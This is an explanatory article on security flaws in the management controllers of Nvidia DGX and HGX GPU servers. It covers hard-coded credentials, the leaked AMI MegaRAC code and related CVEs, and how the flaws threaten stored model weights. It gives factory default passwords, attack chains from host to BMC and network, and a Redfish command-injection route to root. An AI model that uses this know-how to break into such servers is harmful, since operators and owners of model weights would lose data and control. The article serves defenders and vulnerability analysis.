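# BMC vulnerabilities in Nvidia DGX and HGX GPU systems

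## The management controllers inside DGX and HGX systems

Nvidia sells its hardware for large AI models in two main forms. A DGX is a complete GPU server, or a rack of them, that Nvidia designs and sells under its own name. An HGX is a board carrying several GPUs, around which other manufacturers, including Dell and Lenovo, build servers. Each of these machines contains at least one baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer that administrators use to switch the server on and off, read its temperatures, repair it remotely and replace its firmware, the low-level software on its chips. Nvidia's recent systems have another controller on the GPU board, the HGX Management Controller (HMC), which monitors and updates the GPUs and the links between them.

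Since 2020 Nvidia has published security bulletins about flaws in these controllers. Many of the flaws are in firmware that Nvidia bought from American Megatrends (AMI), whose MegaRAC product runs the BMCs of many server makers. The flaws matter beyond server administration because some DGX and HGX systems hold the weights of frontier AI models. The weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who copies them has the model.

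### What one login reaches

*Lights Out*, a 2026 talk by the security researcher HD Moore, describes a BMC as "an always-on server attached to your server". A BMC has its own processor, memory, flash storage, operating system and list of accounts. On Supermicro's motherboards, it is an ASPEED AST2600 controller chip, as Supermicro documents. The chip runs on standby power, so it starts as soon as someone plugs the server in, before the host (the server proper, with its processors, memory and operating system) has run any code. It keeps running after the host shuts down, until someone cuts the mains power.

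Because the BMC runs separately from the host, an administrator can use it to recover a server whose operating system has crashed. This separation also helps an intruder, because security software on the host does not run on the BMC, and reinstalling the operating system or replacing the disk does not change the BMC's firmware, which is stored on a flash chip.

One administrator login typically gives:

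- Power control: turning the host on or off, or resetting it.
- KVM (keyboard, video and mouse): the host's screen appears in a browser, and the administrator types as if sitting in front of the machine.
- Boot media: a disk image on the administrator's own computer shows up on the host as a USB drive, and the host can start from it.
- Firmware updates, for the BMC itself and for other parts of the server.
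- The serial console, a plain-text terminal on the host.

Nvidia's *Using the Baseboard Management Controller (BMC)*, from the manual for the DGX H100 and H200, describes a single web page whose menu includes most of this, along with user accounts and network settings. Administrators can also use the menu to download, and in some cases erase, the event and audit logs, and these functions would be useful to an intruder too.

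These functions are most powerful in combination. Someone who can attach a disk image, restart the server and type at its console may be able to start a different operating system without knowing any password on the host. Nvidia's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* describes how the company's Offensive Security Research (OSR) team, which attacks Nvidia's own products to find flaws, used KVM and the boot settings in a similar way to get a command line on a host.

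Full administrator rights may not be necessary. Moore examined the privilege levels that different makers' firmware assigns to each command. The serial console needed only "Callback", a level below that of an ordinary user, in 19 of 22 product entries. The middle level, "Operator", was enough to switch the host on and off in 24 of 25. These levels come from the firmware's own tables, and a given device might enforce stricter ones.

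### Who supplies which controller

In a DGX, Nvidia is responsible for the whole machine, including any firmware it bought from other companies. In an HGX server, Nvidia shares responsibility with the server's manufacturer, which supplies the motherboard and its BMC, while Nvidia supplies the GPU board with its HMC. Dell's *PowerEdge* support note describes using iDRAC, Dell's BMC, to install Dell's update package for Nvidia's HGX H100 board. Cisco publishes its own BMC instructions and upgrade script for the UCS C880A M8 GPU server.

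The owner of a Dell server with an HGX board has to follow security notices from at least two companies. Dell announces and repairs flaws in iDRAC, and Nvidia does the same for the HMC, although Nvidia's fix may arrive inside a Dell package. Servers with identical GPUs can have quite different BMC flaws, and the same flaw can affect servers with different GPUs if their makers both bought firmware from AMI.

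According to Nvidia's *About Firmware Updates*, the BMC in a DGX H100 sits on the motherboard tray with the main processors, and the HMC sits on the GPU tray with the GPUs and the NVSwitches, which connect the GPUs to each other.

Firmware updates show that control passes from the administrator to the BMC, then to the HMC, and then to the GPU. On the DGX B300, according to Nvidia's *Firmware Update Steps*, the administrator runs a tool called nvfwupd and gives it the BMC's network address, a BMC user name and password, and a firmware package for the GPU tray. Everything goes to the BMC's address, and the administrator never logs in to the HMC. The update covers all the parts of the GPU tray in parallel, including the GPUs' own firmware and the NVSwitches.

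The GB200 generation keeps that order but puts more of the machine behind the HMC. In its firmware guide for the DGX GB200, Nvidia (2025) instructs administrators to send two bundles to the BMC, first one for the BMC and then one for the HMC, with a full power cycle in between because the BMC lacks the memory to hold both. According to the release notes for the same system (Nvidia, 2026), the BMC bundle holds firmware for the BMC and for the security chip that guards it. The HMC bundle holds firmware for the HMC, the GPUs and several helper chips, and also the SBIOS, the code that the host's own processors use to start up. Lenovo's *Update the compute tray firmware* describes the same arrangement for a GB300 machine, where updating the HMC automatically updates the processors and the GPUs. Calling the HMC a "GPU-board controller" is therefore slightly misleading in these systems.

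(A trap for anyone reading the inventories: the HMC appears there as "HGX_FW_BMC_0". The server's actual BMC is "FW_BMC_0" on the DGX GB200.)

Control of the BMC does not automatically give control of the GPUs. Nvidia signs its firmware packages, so an attacker who can send a package still cannot install arbitrary code, as long as the signature checks work. Nvidia also treats the step from BMC to HMC as a security boundary. In 2025 it disclosed a vulnerability, CVE-2025-23337, that could let a BMC administrator gain administrator access to the HMC. The BMC can work while the host is off, but it may not be able to reach the GPUs then. Dell notes that iDRAC does not list the GPU board in its inventory when the server is off.

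Most details of how the two controllers communicate are not public. Nvidia's *Collateral References* lists the specification for managing the Hopper HGX board (the H100 generation) only by its document number in NVOnline, Nvidia's partner portal.

### Which firmware runs where

Nvidia's manuals rarely name the company or project behind a controller's firmware, so part of the answer has to come from inference.

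For the oldest systems there is little doubt. Nvidia's own vulnerability descriptions from 2020 name AMI's firmware in the DGX-1, DGX-2 and DGX A100.

The evidence for the DGX H100 is circumstantial but strong. OSR names AMI as the vendor of the BMC firmware it analyzed, and Nvidia's account of that work uses the DGX H100 as its example of a system that depends on a BMC. OSR found that this firmware stores user accounts in a Redis database, and the DGX H100 manual explains how to recover from a corrupted Redis database. INCIBE's *CVE-2023-25529* (2023), an entry in the Spanish cybersecurity institute's database, describes the same leak of session tokens in the H100 and A100 BMCs. The BMC settings in Nvidia's *Using the BMC*, from the A100 manual, also match the H100's item for item, including unusual ones such as "PAM Order Settings".

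For the DGX B300, the only evidence of who wrote the BMC firmware is its resemblance to the H100's. The B300 edition of Nvidia's *Using the Baseboard Management Controller (BMC)* shows nearly the same menus and the same network ports as the H100 edition. That suggests the same family of firmware, but a manufacturer can copy an interface onto new code. For the B200, Nvidia's *Firmware Update Steps* confirm that GPU tray updates go through the BMC, but don't identify who wrote the BMC's software.

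Nvidia probably moved away from AMI firmware with the GB200. The system's BMC and HMC firmware carry the same version name, GB200Nvl-25.06-A, which suggests that they share code. Moore lists Nvidia among the companies that build on OpenBMC, an open-source BMC firmware project, but doesn't say for which products. The GB200 release notes list component versions but don't name a maker. For the GB300, Nvidia (2026) also lists the BMC and HMC as separate components.

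| System | BMC firmware | Controller on the GPU board | Basis for the BMC entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| DGX-1, DGX-2 | AMI | Not established | Nvidia's 2020 vulnerability descriptions |
| DGX A100 | AMI | Not established | Nvidia's 2020 vulnerability descriptions |
| DGX H100/H200 | AMI, very likely | HMC, firmware maker not established | OSR's account, the Redis database, a flaw in common with the A100 |
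| DGX B200 | Not established | GPU tray updates through the BMC | None |
| DGX B300 | AMI, plausibly | HMC, firmware maker not established | Menus and ports match the H100's |
| DGX GB200/GB300 | OpenBMC, probably | HMC, probably the same code as the BMC | Common version name on the GB200; Moore's list of OpenBMC users |

Because of these gaps, the owner of a B200 can't tell from the manual whether a newly announced flaw in MegaRAC or OpenBMC affects that machine, and has to wait for Nvidia to say.

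### IPMI, Redfish and the management network

Administrators control a BMC through one of two standard interfaces. The older one, IPMI, is a compact binary protocol that uses network port 623. Some of its weaknesses are part of the standard. When a client starts to log in with a valid account name, the BMC returns a hash computed from that account's password before authenticating the client, which lets an attacker guess the password offline. Security researchers published this flaw in 2013, and any controller that follows the standard still has it.

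Redfish, the newer interface, takes requests over HTTPS like an ordinary web service, and Nvidia's update tool can use it. Moore recommends turning IPMI off and using Redfish alone, though Redfish implementations also have flaws. Nvidia's manuals for the DGX H100 and B300 list the ports to leave open. These include the ports for both interfaces and separate ones for KVM, virtual CD drives, the monitoring protocol SNMP and several discovery services, each handled by another program on the BMC that takes input from the network.

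BMCs belong on a management network, which carries only administrative traffic and can't be reached by ordinary users or from the internet. Nvidia's deployment guide for clusters of DGX B200 systems includes a separate out-of-band network for BMC access, and the company advises customers to isolate BMCs and never expose them to the internet. The machine doesn't enforce this, and in the DGX H100 manual Nvidia simply tells the owner to connect the BMC's port to "your LAN". On some other servers the BMC has no port of its own and uses the host's, so it is subject to network rules written for the host.

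### Where an attacker can start

Moore distinguishes three positions, and they need different things.

An attacker on the management network needs either a credential for the BMC or a flaw that can be exploited without one. Credentials are sometimes easy to guess. For example, Nvidia's update procedure for the DGX B300 includes a reset that returns the BMC's user name and password to the factory default, "admin" for both, until the administrator sets a new login. Network isolation is the main protection here, but it fails if the attacker takes over an administrator's workstation or another BMC on the same segment.

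An attacker who controls the host's operating system often doesn't need a BMC password. The host and the BMC share internal channels, which let an administrator at the server set the BMC's network address, for example. In OpenBMC's standard code, commands that arrive over one of these channels automatically get administrator rights, so whoever controls the host can add a BMC account or change a password. This is a concern for companies that rent out whole servers, because every customer controls a host. Nvidia has added optional ways to restrict host access to the BMC on the DGX H100. According to Nvidia's change log, BMC version 24.01.05 lets the owner limit the host's access to IPMI or hide IPMI from it, and version 24.07.12 can block the operating system's direct Redfish path while keeping the one that the host's startup firmware uses.

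The remaining place an attacker can start from is another component inside the machine, such as a network card, a power supply or a second-hand adapter board. The BMC requests descriptions from these components over an internal bus, and Moore found that nothing on that bus authenticates the component that replies. An attacker who controls a component can therefore send false lengths and counts to try to crash or take over the BMC's software. This is the least likely starting point for most attackers because it requires tampering with hardware or a component's firmware, but a firewall around the management network can't block it.

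### How to read a security bulletin

A security bulletin is Nvidia's public notice about one or more vulnerabilities. Each vulnerability has a CVE number, a public identifier that all companies and databases use for the same flaw. Nvidia's index lists eleven CVEs in the bulletin of 11 January 2024 for the DGX H100 and A100. Nvidia announced that from 1 October 2026 it would publish bulletins on GitHub in machine-readable formats and keep them all available on its website.

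The most useful details in an advisory for an owner are the affected and fixed versions. INCIBE's *CVE-2023-25528* (2023), which covers a flaw in the DGX H100's BMC, lists firmware versions before 23.08.18 as affected. These are BMC firmware versions, so updating the GPU driver or operating system does not take a system out of the affected range.

A CVSS base score rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10. The scorer answers eight questions about the flaw, and a formula converts the answers into the score. Five questions cover how an attacker reaches the flaw and what boundary the attack crosses, and the other three cover the damage. The Vulners database's copy of Nvidia's *Security Bulletin* (2023) for the DGX H100 lists the answers behind a 9.8, the same score that INCIBE gives CVE-2023-25528. Tenable's *CVE-2025-23337* (2025) lists the answers for the flaw between BMC and HMC, which scores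 6.7.

| Question | DGX H100 BMC, 9.8 | BMC to HMC, 6.7 |
|---|---|---|
| From where can the attacker strike? | Anywhere on a connected network | Only from within the system |
| Does success depend on special conditions? | No | No |
| What rights must the attacker already have? | None | High (BMC administrator) |
| Must some other person do something, such as click a link? | No | No |
| Does the damage spread beyond the component's own security authority? | No | No |
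| Loss of confidentiality | High | High |
| Loss of integrity (unauthorized changes) | High | High |
| Loss of availability | High | High |

Both kinds of flaw can do the same damage. One is rated critical (9.8) and the other medium (6.7) only because they differ in the access and privileges an attacker needs. That is reasonable for a flaw considered alone, but a base score doesn't account for combinations. If a machine has both kinds, an attacker who takes over the BMC through the 9.8 flaw then meets the conditions for exploiting the 6.7 flaw.

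Scores also depend on who answers the questions. Nvidia scores its own vulnerabilities, and the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) may score them again from the public description. OpenCVE's *CVE-2023-25531* (2023) shows that a DGX H100 flaw entered the public record on 20 September 2023 without a score and received a 9.8 two days later. An analyst who assumes that the BMC is on an isolated management network might answer "adjacent network" to the question about location, while another might answer "network". If every other answer matches the 9.8 column, choosing "adjacent network" lowers the score to 8.8 and the label from "critical" to "high". When two sources disagree about a BMC flaw, the eight answers are a better guide than the score, because an owner can check them against the actual network.

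## 2020: hard-coded credentials in the first DGX servers

Nvidia published the first of its BMC bulletins in October 2020, covering nine flaws in the AMI firmware of the DGX-1, DGX-2 and DGX A100. Members of SCADA StrangeLove, a project that focuses on the security of industrial control systems, reported the flaws. They came across the DGX controllers while studying the software and hardware around machine-learning models.

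Two of them, Denis Kolegov and Anton Nikolaev, presented early results in *Machine Learning Implementation Security in the Wild* (2019). The team had written a tool called Grinder, which merges results from Shodan and Censys, two search engines for internet-connected devices, and runs further checks on what it finds. It found many machine-learning tools open to the internet, most without a login and some with unchanged default passwords. The management systems the team searched for included the BMCs of the DGX-1 and DGX-2. For the DGX-1, Kolegov and Nikolaev also gave default passwords for SNMP, the monitoring protocol.

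The disclosure came on 28 October 2020, the day Nvidia released its first fixes. SCADA StrangeLove's *NVIDIA DGX machine learning servers vulnerabilities* (2020) credits Sergey Gordeychik, Kolegov, Maria Nedyak, Roman Palkin and Nikolaev. Gordeychik presented the work at the CodeBlue conference in Japan and at the Standoff365 event. According to SCADA StrangeLove's *Vulnerabilities of Machine Learning Infrastructure (Slides/Video)* (2020), the talk also covered flaws in machine-learning frameworks, medical imaging systems and face-recognition cameras.

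### The nine flaws

Nvidia's ratings below come from SecurityWeek's *NVIDIA Patches AMI BMC Vulnerabilities Impacting Several Major Vendors*. The second set of scores comes from INCIBE's database, except the score for CVE-2020-11484, which comes from NIST, the US standards institute that runs the National Vulnerability Database.

| CVE | Flaw | Nvidia's rating | Other score | Affected systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
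| CVE-2020-11483 | Hard-coded credentials | 9.8, critical | 9.8 | DGX-1, DGX-2 |
| CVE-2020-11484 | An administrator can obtain the hash of a BMC user's password | 8.4, high | 4.9 | DGX-1, possibly DGX-2 |
| CVE-2020-11487 | Hard-coded 1024-bit RSA key with weak ciphers | 8.2, high | 7.5 | DGX-1, DGX-2, DGX A100 |
| CVE-2020-11485 | The web interface accepts forged requests | 8.1, high | None found | DGX-1 |
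| CVE-2020-11486 | The BMC may automatically process files that an attacker uploads | 8.1, high | None found | DGX-1, possibly DGX-2 |
| CVE-2020-11615 | Hard-coded RC4 key | 7.5, high | 7.5 | DGX-1 |
| CVE-2020-11488 | No validation of the key that verifies firmware signatures | Medium | 6.7 | DGX-1, DGX-2 |
| CVE-2020-11489 | Default SNMP passwords | Medium | None found | DGX-1, possibly DGX-2 |
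| CVE-2020-11616 | Weak random numbers in the IPMI code | Low | 7.5 | DGX-1 |

SecurityWeek counted one critical flaw, five high, two medium and one low. Threatpost's *NVIDIA Patches Critical Bug in High-Performance Servers* lists four high and three medium. The difference is almost certainly CVE-2020-11615, whose score of 7.5 is in the "high" range of the standard scale (7.0 to 8.9), so SecurityWeek's count is better. Cybersecurity Help's *Multiple vulnerabilities in NVIDIA DGX servers* (2020) uses its own labels and lists only two high, three medium and four low.

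Nvidia and NIST scored two of the flaws very differently. CVE Details' *Vulnerability Details : CVE-2020-11484* reproduces the inputs behind NIST's 4.9 for the password-hash flaw. NIST assumed that the attacker must already be an administrator, that the damage stays within the component, and that only confidentiality suffers. Nvidia's 8.4 can't rest on the same first two assumptions, because they cap the score at 7.2 even if the attacker can do every kind of damage. Nvidia must have assumed either that a lesser account is enough or that the damage spreads. The second assumption would be reasonable, since an attacker who cracks one hash can get into every BMC if a company uses the same password for all of them.

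Nvidia gives the weak random numbers a low severity rating, while INCIBE's *CVE-2020-11616* (2020) gives them 7.5. The scoring formula gives 7.5 to a flaw that lets anyone on the network read everything, but change nothing, without logging in. An analyst could easily reach that score from Nvidia's one-sentence description alone, which ends with "may lead to information disclosure". Nvidia knew what the random numbers were for, so its lower rating is probably more accurate.

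Nvidia said that an attacker needs network access to the BMC to exploit any of the nine vulnerabilities. That is slightly misleading for the forged requests (CVE-2020-11485), which Positive Technologies' *Nvidia · Nvidia Dgx · CVE-2020-11485* lists for the DGX-1 only. The attacker uses an administrator's browser to reach the BMC and never connects to the management network directly. When an administrator who is logged in to the BMC opens a malicious web page in the same browser, the page makes the browser send a command, which the BMC accepts because it comes from a logged-in session.

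### Why hard-coded credentials are so serious

A BMC normally checks each login against a list of accounts that the owner controls. A hard-coded credential is a password or key that the manufacturer wrote into the firmware, so every unit with that firmware contains the same one.

An attacker has to find a hard-coded credential only once to log in to any unit they can reach. Manufacturers often publish firmware as downloadable updates, and anyone who owns a server can read a copy from its flash chip. The attacker can unpack the firmware on an ordinary computer, search it for passwords and keys, and test them on their own machine. The victim can't see this search, and the login looks valid.

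Changing the administrator's password doesn't help, because the hard-coded credential doesn't depend on it. A factory reset doesn't help either, because it leaves the firmware unchanged. Until the manufacturer writes new firmware and the owner installs it, the only real protection is to keep attackers off the management network.

Hard-coded credentials, like ordinary firmware bugs, are present on every unit with the same firmware version. Exploiting a memory error usually takes skill, and a failed attempt may crash the controller, but a hard-coded password works every time for anyone who has it. Once someone posts the password online, it can't be made secret again.

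Nvidia didn't publish which account or service the credentials in CVE-2020-11483 give access to. The severity score of 9.8 implies that an attacker needs no other login. INCIBE's *CVE-2020-11483* (2020) lists the DGX-1 and DGX-2 as affected but not the newer A100.

### Hard-coded keys

Of these flaws, only the hard-coded RSA key affected the A100, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2020-11487* (2020). Nvidia fixed the older systems first and the A100 in 2021. RSA keys come in pairs, with a public key that a device shares and a private key that it keeps secret. The device uses the private key to prove its identity, for example when a browser connects over HTTPS. Nvidia didn't specify which service used the hard-coded key, but the phrase "weak ciphers" suggests encrypted connections like these.

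If so, someone who extracts the private key from one copy of the firmware can impersonate any of these BMCs. They would still have to get between the administrator and the real controller, but then they could capture the password as the administrator typed it. Changing the password wouldn't help, because they could capture the new one too. With some older ciphers, they could also record encrypted traffic and decrypt it later, even if the firmware had been updated since.

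The RSA key was also only 1024 bits long, a length NIST had stopped accepting for new signatures at the end of 2013. The short length matters less here because an attacker who can copy a private key doesn't need to crack it.

The third hard-coded secret was a key for RC4, an old cipher that uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt. Anyone with the firmware could therefore read whatever the key protected, though Nvidia didn't say what that was. INCIBE's *CVE-2020-11615* (2020) classifies it, like the other two, as "Use of Hard-coded Credentials".

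CVE-2020-11488 is a flaw in how the DGX-1 and DGX-2 check BMC firmware updates. Before a BMC installs an update, it should use the manufacturer's public key to check the signature, but the firmware on these servers didn't validate that key. An attacker could presumably sign malicious firmware with their own key, supply the matching public key, and pass the check. INCIBE's *CVE-2020-11488* (2020) scores the flaw only 6.7, but it is more serious when combined with the hard-coded credentials, because an attacker whose login carried the right to update firmware could stay on the controller indefinitely.

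### Shared secrets in newer firmware

Manufacturers have kept making these mistakes. Binarly's *Use of RSA test keys for BMC RoT implementation* reports that several Supermicro servers verified their BMC firmware with a test key labeled "DO NOT TRUST". To exploit this, an attacker needs administrator rights on the BMC and the private half of the key. Binarly thinks an attacker could quite possibly obtain the private half, since people rarely guard test keys well. Moore's 2026 survey includes a manufacturer whose BMC reads its signature-checking key from a file that an attacker can replace, a fault much like CVE-2020-11488.

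Moore found 13,669 devices using a private key that anyone can extract from published firmware. AMI's public firmware contains the private key of the authority that issues certificates for logging in to Redfish, so anyone who extracts the key can issue their own. On a Huawei controller, a built-in SNMP key gives full administrator rights and still works after the owner resets the administrator's password. Dell used one key for initial setup across four generations of iDRAC, but Moore rates that risk as low.

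The location of a secret also matters for stored passwords. IPMI requires the BMC to have each password in its original form, so the BMC can't store only a one-way hash. It has to encrypt the password and keep the decryption key somewhere. According to Moore, Lenovo's controller keeps a separate key for each board in a security chip. OpenBMC derives each unit's key from a file stored beside the passwords, so anyone who can read a unit's files can decrypt its passwords. Supermicro's key is a constant in the firmware, and it decrypts the password database exported from any unit. Nvidia's OSR team later found encrypted passwords stored next to their keys in AMI firmware.

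Default passwords are a milder problem because owners can change them, but many don't. Moore found the AMI and ASRock default, "superuser", on 1,138 devices and Dell's "calvin" on 1,442. CVE-2020-11489 also involves default passwords, in this case for SNMP. In Moore's scan, 11,761 controllers of various makes accepted their default SNMP password, and nearly all returned a list of neighboring devices on the network.

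Some manufacturers now give each unit its own password, printed on a label. This stops one password from opening every server, but the passwords can be too short. Help Net Security's *Exposed BMCs hand out password hashes before login* (2026) describes tests by the security company Lava. Supermicro's factory passwords are ten capital letters, which allows about 141 trillion combinations. Lava estimates that eight GPUs could try them all in an hour against the hash that IPMI returns. HPE's shorter factory passwords took 32 seconds. Lava also tested two Supermicro servers at a US company that rents out GPU machines and recovered both factory passwords.

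### DGX servers on the open internet

Gordeychik told Threatpost that finding "a number of vulnerable servers online" had prompted the research, but he gave no figure. The text of the 2019 slides includes a figure for Kubeflow, a system for running machine-learning jobs (more than 300 hosts), but none for DGX controllers. So DGX systems were exposed online in 2020, but the number is unknown.

Current counts of exposed BMCs cover all manufacturers. Lava found 36,872 BMCs reachable from the public internet, and 24,650 of them sent a password hash before login. Supermicro made most of the controllers that responded. Moore's scan found 40,634 hosts that answer IPMI, close enough to Lava's count to suggest that both are roughly right. Neither figure supports an estimate for DGX systems, whose owners may be more careful than average.

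Gordeychik described how an attacker could reach BMCs that aren't on the internet by moving from one server's operating system to its BMC, and then over the management network to the rest of the data center. Hard-coded credentials make this much easier because the ones that work on the first BMC also work on every other BMC with the same firmware. Gordeychik called access to the management network "game over" for the target. That is fair for a network full of unpatched DGX-1s, but too strong for one where each BMC has its own password and no known flaws.

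### Why other manufacturers' servers had the same flaws

AMI wrote the firmware, and Quanta, a Taiwanese server manufacturer, built the BMC board that Nvidia put in its DGX machines. Gordeychik said Nvidia had to push several vendors to get the flaws fixed.

SCADA StrangeLove also listed twelve AMI customers whose products looked affected: ASRock Rack, ASUS, DEPO Computers, Gigabyte, Gooxi, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, IBM, Lenovo, Mikrobits, NetApp, Quanta and TYAN. The researchers didn't publish tests of each one, and a company that buys firmware can keep the code but change the keys and passwords. The DGX-1's default SNMP passwords, for example, are "qct.public" and "qct.private". Quanta's server business is called QCT, so Quanta probably chose them.

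AMI told SecurityWeek that an outside firm it had hired to audit the firmware found the flaws before Nvidia reported them, and that AMI had sent patches to its customers. It gave no dates. If AMI's account is right, two teams found the same flaws independently, which suggests that an attacker with a copy of the firmware could have found them too.

Owners of the other companies' servers were unlikely to learn about this from the vulnerability databases. Nvidia had registered the CVEs, and their descriptions begin with "NVIDIA DGX servers". INCIBE's machine-readable entries pair the DGX models with a product called "bmc_firmware" and list its maker as Intel, although the descriptions name AMI. A Gigabyte owner who searched for their server's model, or ran a scanner that matches product names, would have found nothing.

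## December 2022 to July 2023: flaws in shared AMI code reach the A100 generation

The next group of flaws became public under AMI's name, so this time owners of Gigabyte or Lenovo servers had a chance of learning about them. In August 2022 Eclypsium, a firmware security company, heard that AMI source code was on a leak site. According to Eclypsium's second *BMC&C* article, published in July 2023, the code came from a ransomware attack on Gigabyte and had been online for more than a year. The attackers had forgotten to link the last part of the archive, and Eclypsium got it by guessing the file's address.

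Eclypsium searched the code for vulnerabilities in case attackers were doing the same, and reported five to AMI. Three became public in December 2022 and two in January 2023. Eclypsium's *BMC&C* lists seventeen companies known to have used MegaRAC, including Nvidia.

### How one supplier's flaw spreads

AMI sells MegaRAC to server makers, and each maker adapts it to its own boards. When AMI fixes a flaw, each maker has to add the fix to its own version, then build, test and release new firmware. Servers remain unpatched until their owners install it.

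Hardware makers responded to the December flaws in very different ways. GIGABYTE's *Firmware Update for Security Vulnerabilities Associated with AMI MegaRAC Baseboard Management Controller* (2022) announced new firmware on 13 December, with one version for each of two controller chips. Lenovo's *AMI MegaRAC SP-X BMC Vulnerabilities* covers the same three CVEs and describes the problem as industry-wide. NetApp (2022) published its notice on 15 December and two weeks later moved the controllers of its 8300, 8700 and A400 storage systems to the list of unaffected products. Inspur told Eclypsium that none of its products were affected. Nvidia announced in its December bulletin that the DGX A100 was affected and that it planned a fix for May 2023.

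Knowing that a server runs MegaRAC isn't enough to tell whether it has a particular MegaRAC flaw. Version numbers don't help either, because each maker numbers its firmware differently. Gigabyte fixed the flaws in versions 12.60.39 and 13.04.12, and Nvidia fixed them on the DGX A100 in version 00.20.04.

AMI also inherits flaws from third-party code. Eclypsium found that MegaRAC contained an outdated copy of qDecoder, an open-source library that handles web requests. The library's developers had fixed a vulnerability in June 2022, but the MegaRAC build that Eclypsium tested did not yet include the fix.

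### The four Eclypsium flaws that reached the DGX A100

| CVE | What the attacker gains | What the attacker needs | Eclypsium's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2022-40259 | Full control of the BMC through Redfish | Any BMC account | 9.9, critical |
| CVE-2022-40242 | Full control of the BMC through a default password | Network access, and a BMC where the account is active | 8.3, high |
| CVE-2022-26872 | A user's account, by hijacking a password reset | The username, and a reset in progress | 8.3, high |
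| CVE-2022-2827 | Confirmation that a username exists | Network access | 7.5, high |

CVE-2022-40259 is a command injection flaw in MegaRAC's Redfish service, which passed part of a request's URL to the BMC's command line. An attacker could put a command in the URL, and the BMC would run it as root, the account with full rights over its operating system. The attacker needed only a BMC account with the lowest privilege level, "Callback".

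CVE-2022-40242 concerns a built-in account called "sysadmin" that has root rights. Eclypsium found the hash of its password in the firmware, cracked it, and then discovered online mentions of the password dating back to 2014. Anyone who knows the password can log in over SSH, a standard remote command line, unless the account is disabled on that device.

The other two flaws are in the password reset. By changing one value in a reset request, an attacker can learn whether an account name exists (CVE-2022-2827). MegaRAC can also email a one-time code to a user who has forgotten a password, but it didn't tie the code to the person resetting the password. An attacker who knows the username and gets the timing right can set the new password as the real user enters the code (CVE-2022-26872). This attack only works if the owner has set up email on the BMC, and the attacker may have to trick the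 user into starting a reset.

Eclypsium describes how an attacker could find a valid username with CVE-2022-2827, guess the password, and then use CVE-2022-40259 to go from that account to root.

In its March 2023 bulletin, Nvidia labeled CVE-2022-40259 critical and CVE-2022-40242 and CVE-2022-2827 high, as Eclypsium did. This agreement is only weak support for the ratings, because Nvidia presented the vulnerabilities as reported by AMI and didn't publish its own scores.

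Two of the ratings are questionable. One is the 8.3 for the default password, which is based on the assumption that someone other than the attacker has to do something. But Eclypsium writes that the attack needs only remote access to the device, and if no one else has to act, the formula gives 9.0, which is critical. Nvidia had rated the DGX-1's hard-coded credentials 9.8.

The severity score of 7.5 for confirming usernames looks too high. The score is based on a high loss of confidentiality, although the attacker learns only which usernames exist. In December 2022, Nvidia gave a score of 5.3 to CVE-2022-42288, a flaw in the DGX A100's IPMI code that also lets an attacker guess valid usernames.

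### The June 2023 bulletin

In its bulletin of 30 June 2023, Nvidia said all four flaws affected the DGX A100 and the DGX A800, a variant for the Chinese market. It said the DGX-1, the DGX-2 and the DGX Station workstations were unaffected.

The same Nvidia bulletin also covers flaws outside the BMC. The Vulners database's record of the bulletin links it to AMD's processor advisories and to CVEs such as CVE-2021-26402 and CVE-2021-39298. These flaws are in AMD's processor firmware, which Nvidia distributes as part of the SBIOS, the host's boot firmware. An A100 owner therefore needed both BMC version 00.20.04 for the AMI flaws and SBIOS version 1.21 for the processor firmware flaws.

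The June entry in Nvidia's index of bulletins lists only two CVEs, both Nvidia's own, and omits the AMI flaws. Someone who searched the index for CVE-2022-40259 would not have found the bulletin that fixed it on the A100.

Nvidia also changed its account of the DGX Station A100. In December 2022 it said the first three flaws did not affect this workstation. In March 2023 it released a fix for those flaws and listed every BMC version before 2.01.00 as affected. The June bulletin again called the workstation unaffected, which might have been true of a patched machine if only those three flaws were at issue. But Nvidia's *DGX Station A100 System Firmware Changes* lists CVE-2022-26872, the password-reset flaw, as fixed in BMC version 2.09.00 and as affecting all earlier versions. Version 2.09.00 came in update 24.1.1, presumably from January 2024. The Station A100 probably had all four flaws,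 and an owner who relied on the June bulletin would have had no reason to look for another update.

### The flaws that Nvidia found itself

While Eclypsium worked from leaked source code, Nvidia's OSR team attacked the BMCs in the company's own machines. In the December 2022 bulletin, Nvidia credited OSR with twenty flaws in the DGX A100 and DGX Station A100, fifteen in the BMC and five in the SBIOS.

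The March 2023 bulletin covers the DGX-2, DGX A100 and DGX Station A100. Nvidia credits OSR with eight of the bulletin's CVEs. All eight had already appeared in December for the DGX A100, and the March bulletin added the DGX-2 to the systems they affect.

| CVE | Where | Flaw | Nvidia's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2022-42274 | BMC | Buffer overflow in the IPMI code | 7.8 |
| CVE-2022-42289 | BMC | Command injection through the web API | 7.2 |
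| CVE-2022-42290 | BMC | Command injection through the web API | 7.2 |
| CVE-2022-42280 | BMC | Path traversal in the web API's authorization code | 7.1 |
| CVE-2022-42282 | BMC | Reading of arbitrary files through the web API | 6.5 |
| CVE-2022-42283 | BMC | Buffer overflow in the IPMI code | 6.4 |
| CVE-2022-42287 | BMC | Upload and download of arbitrary files through IPMI | 6.0 |
| CVE-2022-42286 | SBIOS | Flaw in the startup stage that selects a boot device | 6.0 |

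Seven of the eight are BMC flaws, if Nvidia's descriptions are right. The bulletin's list of fixes conflicts with those descriptions. It places both command injections with the SBIOS update, and CVE-2023-0201, which Nvidia describes as an SBIOS flaw, with the BMC update. In December, Nvidia had listed the two command injections under BMC firmware for the A100, so the March list is very likely wrong. The mistake doesn't affect owners who install everything in the DGX-2's update package, 23.3.1, which contains both the BMC and the SBIOS firmware. An owner who updated only the SBIOS to fix the command injections would probably still have them.

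For the DGX A100, the March bulletin added two SBIOS flaws, CVE-2023-0202 and CVE-2023-0206. Both let an attacker modify memory that the processor reserves for its most privileged code. SBIOS version 1.18 fixed them. Nvidia had already recommended that version to A100 owners in December, so those who had installed it were protected before Nvidia disclosed the flaws.

Some of the more serious BMC flaws from December do not appear in the DGX-2's list. CVE-2022-42271, another buffer overflow in the IPMI code, had the highest score, 8.4. CVE-2022-42275 let the host use the BMC, without logging in, to write to the flash chip that stores the host's boot firmware, which bypassed secure boot protections. CVE-2022-42284 exposed BMC passwords to the host, and the passwords were only obfuscated. The last two flaws particularly matter to companies that rent out whole servers.

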